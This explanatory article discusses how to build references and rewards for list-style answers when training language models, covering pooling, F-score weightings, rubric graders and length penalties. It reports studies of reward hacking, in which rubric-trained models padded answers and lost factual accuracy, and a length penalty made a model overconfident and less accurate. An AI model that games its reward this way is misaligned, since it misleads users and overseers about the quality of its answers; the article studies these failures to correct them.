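*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) requires a model in training to give a fixed number of different answers and rewards it for the number that are correct. The model can't pad the list to raise its reward or shorten it to avoid errors. If the fixed number is larger than the number of correct answers, however, the model has to add wrong ones, which don't lower its reward.

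Pooling means collecting the items from several answers and verifying each one. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) automated this for questions with only one official answer. Five search models answered each question 16 times. Other models then judged whether the evidence supported each new answer, and a last step merged different names for the same thing. The process found additional answers for 19.0 per cent of 49,938 questions.

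Zhang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the longer answer keys, with F1 as the main part of its reward. Across four benchmarks, it averaged 48.4 per cent on their F1 measure, against 46.2 per cent for an earlier model with 32 billion parameters. This suggests the approach works, but the keys and the reward changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

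Pooling can't reveal an item that every answer leaves out, and neither can comparing two lists. Zhang and colleagues also discarded all of a model's answers to a question if none of its 16 attempts matched the official answer. They did this to exclude models that couldn't solve the question, but it could also remove valid alternatives.

Pooling lists from a single model may not help. When Chen and colleagues had models write several lists and then verify the items, the resulting lists had an F1 between 0.13 and 0.21, no better than a single attempt.

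The overlap between two answers can give a rough estimate of how many correct items exist. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate is the number of correct items in one list times the number in the other, divided by the number of correct items in both. For A and B this gives 8 × 10 / 8 = 10, the correct total. The method assumes that the two lists omit items independently, so the estimate is too low when both lists come from one model and tend to omit the same items.

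An incomplete reference makes raters too harsh on long lists. One precaution is to test the reference on items that are certainly right. Chen and colleagues did the equivalent with programming tasks, where language models wrote tests to decide whether a program was correct. The tests rejected 58 to 92 per cent of correct programs. Chen and colleagues then discarded every set of tests that rejected a known correct program. The remaining sets rejected at most 5 per cent of correct programs, but they made up only 5 to 39 per cent of the original sets.

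If a simple rule defines the full set, a program can generate the reference list. Models that were poor at writing out such lists could write the rule as a program almost perfectly, with an F1 of about 0.99.

### Separate scores with stated weights

A developer can avoid a weighing bias by collecting separate judgements of correctness and completeness and deciding how to combine them. For Fine-Grained RLHF (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues trained separate reward models for relevance, factual errors and missing information, then added the three scores with adjustable weights.

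Newer systems use different formulas, and the choice of formula can determine whether A or B scores higher. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* defines a good answer partly by a weighted sum of recall and precision. On those two terms alone, B scores higher than A if recall has more than about 45 per cent of their combined weight.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds a bonus for detail to the score for precision:

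F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F)

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Because the bonus is logarithmic, each additional claim adds less than the last. If each list item counts as one claim, B scores higher than A only if λ is above about 0.6. A third term rewards answers that a model grader prefers overall.

*KnowCoder-A1* (2025), a system that answers questions from a database, changes the weights on precision and recall during training. It first scores answers by F0.5, which favors precision, so an answer that names one of two correct items and nothing else gets 0.83. It later switches to F1, which weights the two equally, and the same answer gets 0.67. A would beat B in the first phase and lose to it in the second.

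These formulas all include precision because recall doesn't penalise wrong items. *LongRLVR* (2026), which trains models to find relevant passages in long documents, rejects recall alone because a model could earn full reward by selecting every passage. It instead uses an F-score that can be weighted towards recall.

*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) scores clinical notes by the F1 of their claims. In some runs, notes that scored below 0.6 got no reward. These runs ended with similar results to the others but needed fewer passes through the training data.

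### Rubrics that reward padding

Many recent systems use a *rubric*, a checklist of weighted criteria. A model grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. This suits list questions because each correct item can have its own criterion. But a rubric that only checks for expected content does not penalize anything extra.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions with rubrics. To find undeserved credit, they compared the grader used in training with a panel of three stronger models. When a weak grader scored the medical answers, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With a stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15 and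 21 per cent.

In 36 per cent of these rejected cases, the criterion required several elements and the answer had only some of them. Some of these answers were lists with too few items. Giving each item its own criterion should make this mistake less likely.

The stronger grader didn't prevent padding. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), graders with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but graders without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. Criteria that checked whether content was present carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. The trained model met 42.5 per cent of these criteria, up from 27.6 per cent, and wrote longer answers with more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues also found declines in factual correctness and conciseness. Their evidence for the cause is correlational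 and all the graders were models, but one would expect padding from a rubric that barely penalises it.

Adding a single criterion against wrong items would only partly solve the problem. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten correct items and w points if the list has no wrong items. As a share of the available points, A scores (8 + w) / (10 + w) and B scores 10 / (10 + w), so they tie when w is 2. But B would lose the same w points for fifty wrong items as for two. Once a list probably contains a wrong item, adding doubtful items can raise its score and is unlikely to lower it. A separate penalty for each wrong item avoids this.

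When criteria are added up, a response can also make up for missing a critical one by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. A list that names nine of ten drug interactions but leaves out the only fatal one still scores 0.9 if all ten count equally. The developer can instead group the critical criteria and give credit for the group only if the answer meets all of them. But then a list missing one item from the group gets no more credit for the group than a list missing them all.

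*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly chooses which criteria to score, so that a model can't rely on the same ones every time. If the rubric doesn't penalize wrong items, neither this method nor grouping would add a penalty.

### Correcting the reward model afterwards

If a reward model prefers long answers, a developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They subtracted λ × (number of tokens / 100) from the reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

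The answers became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. When the researchers repeated the training without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases like this, where reducing the reward for one feature leads the model to exploit another that the reward model also scores highly.

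A model that gets less reward for long lists might similarly learn to present short ones as complete. That would make omissions even harder for raters to notice. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't test lists.

A length penalty also applies equally to right and wrong items. In the earlier example, there are 25 candidate items, and the rater gives credit for plausible items, notices 80 per cent of the wrong ones and notices 10 per cent of the omissions. Without the penalty, the model lists the 15 items with more than a 35 per cent chance of being right. If λ is 4, each item takes five tokens, and the reward is in the same units as the rater's points, the penalty is 0.2 points per item, which raises the threshold to 47 per cent. The model then drops five items, on average two right and three wrong, and its F1 stays at 0.79.

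If each item has a short description and takes 20 tokens, the length penalty is 0.8 points per item and the threshold rises to 82 per cent. The model then drops four more items, of which on average 2.8 are right and 1.2 are wrong, and its F1 falls to 0.65. A penalty for each wrong item would target the errors more directly, but the reward model would have to detect them.

Developers may not see these side effects in their usual tests. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction worked, moved the bias elsewhere or went too far. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer, because a trained model writes different answers from those in the test.

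A paper that surveyed 30 published corrections recommends testing a correction on answers that a model produces after optimising for the corrected reward, with at least two starting models. The developer should track length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 corrections was reported with enough evidence to confirm success. For list questions, it would also make sense to track the numbers of right, wrong and missing items.

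### Grading A and B step by step

The procedure below combines several of these remedies. It is an illustration, not a published method. Suppose A and B answer a question about award-winning films with ten correct items.

1. The developer decides who will use the list and sets the weights before anyone grades. An extra film is only a small nuisance, so a right item earns one point and a wrong one costs half a point.
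2. One rater compiles a draft reference from reliable sources without seeing either answer. The draft has nine of the ten correct films.
3. A second rater pools the items from A and B, and ideally from other models' answers too. A and B contain twelve different films, three of which aren't in the draft. The rater looks up these three without knowing which answer they came from, accepts one and rejects two. The reference now has ten films.
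4. A third rater looks for each reference film in each answer and finds eight in A and ten in B.
5. The same rater checks each listed film against the reference and finds no wrong films in A and two in B. If the evidence about a film is unclear, the rater marks it as unresolved and doesn't count it as wrong.
6. A program calculates 8 points for A and 10 − 1 = 9 for B. It stores the counts along with the preference label, so the developer can later change the weights without grading again.

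Pooling changes the result here. Suppose the film missing from the draft reference is one of the two that A lacks. Without the third step, B would have nine right films and three apparently wrong ones, and would score 7.5. A would still score 8 and win.

The weights matter as much as the reference. If software acted on the list without human review, the developer might deduct two points for each wrong item. A would then beat B by 8 points to 6, even though the raters' findings had not changed.

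The full procedure takes far longer than a quick choice between two lists, although one reference works for every answer to the same question. To save time, a company could apply the procedure to a random sample of answers and collect quick ratings of the same pairs. The sample should include lists with and without planted errors, to check that the raters in steps 4 and 5 are reliable. If short lists win much more often in the quick ratings than under the full procedure, the company has evidence of a bias in its labels and an estimate of its size.
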